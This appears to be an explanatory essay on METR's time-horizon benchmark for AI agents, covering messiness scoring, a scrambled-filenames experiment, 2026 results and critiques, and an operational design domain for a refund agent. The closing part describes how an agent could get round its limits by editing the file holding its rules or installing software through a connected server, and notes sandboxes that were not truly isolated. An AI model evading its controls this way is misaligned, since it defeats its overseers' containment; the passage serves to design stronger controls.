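METR's *time horizon* measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, rather than by scoring the environment. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from one second to 30 hours of human work. They timed people in over 800 attempts and ran each AI agent about eight times on each task. They then fitted a logistic curve for each agent, with log t as the task's difficulty and log h as the agent's ability. Here t is the human time for the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, OpenAI's model from early 2025. It doubled about every seven months over those six years.

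Measuring a task's difficulty by the time people take largely avoids the circularity problem, because the measure doesn't use agents' results. The measured difficulty still varies with which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One job took the staff five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and no agent completed it in about 30 attempts. The agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the staff's, so the horizon describes work by a skilled person who is new to the surroundings.

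An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length equals its 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length must separate the tasks it always completed from those it always failed.

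The kind of environment may affect an agent's time horizon. METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent has to work from what is on the screen. An agent with a two-hour horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of only one to three minutes in visual computer use. The tasks differ as well as the environments, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

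### Messiness

Kwa and colleagues looked for other differences by scoring their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which they expected to make real work harder than test tasks. Each factor that is present adds one point. They fall roughly into four groups:

| What the factors concern | Factors |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | Changes without the agent's involvement; a limited resource; opponents that exploit mistakes; real-time coordination; effects with unclear causes |
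| Undoing actions | Hard to reset; a permanent mistake is likely |
| Scoring | Not fully automatic; criteria partly unstated; result must also serve an implied purpose; no supplied way to check the answer |
| Task | Real-life source; novel situation; need to gather information; agent must modify itself; agent must improve itself |

The tasks scored 3.2 on average, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

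They predicted the success rate for each task from its length, then checked whether the difference between the predicted and actual rates was related to messiness. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

This effect can't continue at the same rate for much messier work. Going from the average score of 3.2 to a score of 12 would lower the success rate by 71 percentage points, and few tasks start with a success rate that high. The estimate may also be too high, because the researchers chose factors they expected to be hard for current models. But it leaves out any effect messiness has by slowing people down, because the extra time counts as task length, and the comparison adjusts for length before measuring the effect of messiness.

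The total also gives every factor the same weight. A limited number of guesses and an active opponent each add one point, though the opponent may be far more dangerous. Only the first two groups, which contain seven factors, clearly concern the operating environment.

Agents succeeded less often on messier tasks, but their progress on them was not noticeably slower. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messier and cleaner tasks. This is good evidence against an early plateau on moderately messy tasks, but no task in the suite scored in the top half of the messiness scale.

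Kwa and colleagues also read the records of failed runs. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early. The newer model therefore adapted better to its mistakes, but the researchers found that agents still struggled without clear feedback and rarely looked for information before they needed it. Even successful agents often first guessed the commands for an unfamiliar program, and read the manual in the next folder only after an error.

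### The same question among scrambled files

The best way to isolate the effect of the environment is to change it while keeping the task the same. Kwa and colleagues tried this with a question about how many tasks an agent had completed. The answer was in a report somewhere in a set of folders. They replaced the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones such as "final".

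| | Original names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 24 minutes | 53 minutes |
| o1's success rate | 34% | 50% |

The change more than doubled the time humans took, yet the agent did better. Kwa and colleagues estimated o1's time horizon at about 39 minutes. With that horizon and a typical slope, the fitted curve would predict a drop in the success rate from about 60% to 43%.

The difference came mostly from the wording of the request, which the researchers had also changed. The original request called the document the "AR report", but its name was the "ARA report". The agent often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. The new request said only that the answer was in one of the files, so the agent searched more widely. Chance may also have contributed. If each version had about 50 runs, a difference of 16 percentage points has a 95% interval from about −3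 to 35.

Testing each wording with both the original and the scrambled names, four versions in all, would separate the effects of the two changes. As it stands, the experiment shows that making an environment harder for people doesn't necessarily make it harder for an agent, which is a problem for any scale based on human time. It also shows that a single word in the request can matter more than the names of all the files.

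### Time horizons in 2026

By 2026, METR's test suite had few tasks that the best agents often failed. Testers need enough of these tasks to find where an agent's success rate drops to 50%. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer, but in May it added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

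The result also depends on the shape of the curve. METR (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The consequences for a stricter standard are much larger. Take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, and apply both corrections in full:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
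|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 10 hours | 2 hours | 3 minutes |
| After both corrections | 6.5 hours | 4 hours | 78 minutes |

The last column extends a logistic curve through the other two values. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more tasks and the results would be more sensitive to such choices. But for an agent that handles payments, 99% may be the lowest useful standard, so the published horizons are of little use for judging its capacity to cope.

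On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites another outlet's claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week. Both articles describe rapid progress on tasks that software can check and weaker results on tasks that people have to judge.

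Critics doubt that even a better curve would describe real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's original tasks involved no other agents, and that they rarely limited resources or penalized mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion is too strong, because success rose equally fast on METR's messier tasks, but his objection does apply to environments messier than any in the suite.

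In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of agents. He finds much shorter horizons in real work, and says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If so, messiness may slow progress after all. But employees choose which jobs to give an agent and may choose harder ones as it improves, which would hide part of the progress. Repeating a fixed set of real jobs with each new agent would avoid this problem.

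### An ODD for a software agent

Two proposals resemble parts of an ODD, one dealing with conditions and the other with behaviour. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) recommends that designers identify a domain's constraints and make them available to the AI system in a suitable form. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" so that other developers and agents know how an agent behaves.

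Here is what an ODD might contain for an invented agent that handles refunds for an online shop:

| Attribute | Permitted conditions | Can software enforce the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read orders, issue refunds | Yes |
| Size of refund | Up to £50 | Yes |
| Network | The shop's own servers | Yes, if the isolation works |
| Duration | 30 actions per request | Yes |
| Customers' messages | In English, about an order | Only roughly |

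The analogy with vehicles works better than one might expect for the first four rows. The hospital shuttle can only measure the rain and stop, but software with a £50 refund limit can reject a £51 refund every time. To expand the ODD, a developer can also raise one limit by an exact amount and compare results before and after.

The last row is much weaker. "In English, about an order" covers as many situations as "pedestrians" does for the shuttle, and no short list of attributes determines what the agent should do. "Refund both orders" and "Refund both orders unless the blue one has shipped" have the same language, topic and sender, and nearly the same length. A tester could cover every pair of values of those attributes and never try a condition stated in a subordinate clause. These tests would also leave out messages written to make the agent break its rules.

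An agent can also change its own surroundings. Driving doesn't make it rain, but an agent with a command line may install a program, create an account or start a second agent, and each of these adds something to its environment. An ODD for such an agent therefore needs a condition that road ODDs mostly don't. If f(x, a) is the situation that follows when the agent takes action a in situation x, then

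f(x, a) should be in the ODD for every x in the ODD and every permitted a.

A rule against internet access fails this test if the agent is allowed to edit the file that contains the rule, or to install software through a server that is connected to the internet. The developer has to keep the controls where the agent can't change them and check what each permitted action makes possible. This is feasible for the refund agent but very hard for a general-purpose agent that can write and run any program.

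Even a well-written limit helps only if it is enforced. In several evaluations in 2026, testers assumed the network was isolated when it was not, so the agents' environment was wider than stated and included real organisations' systems. Before each run, testers should therefore try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox by every route the agent could use.
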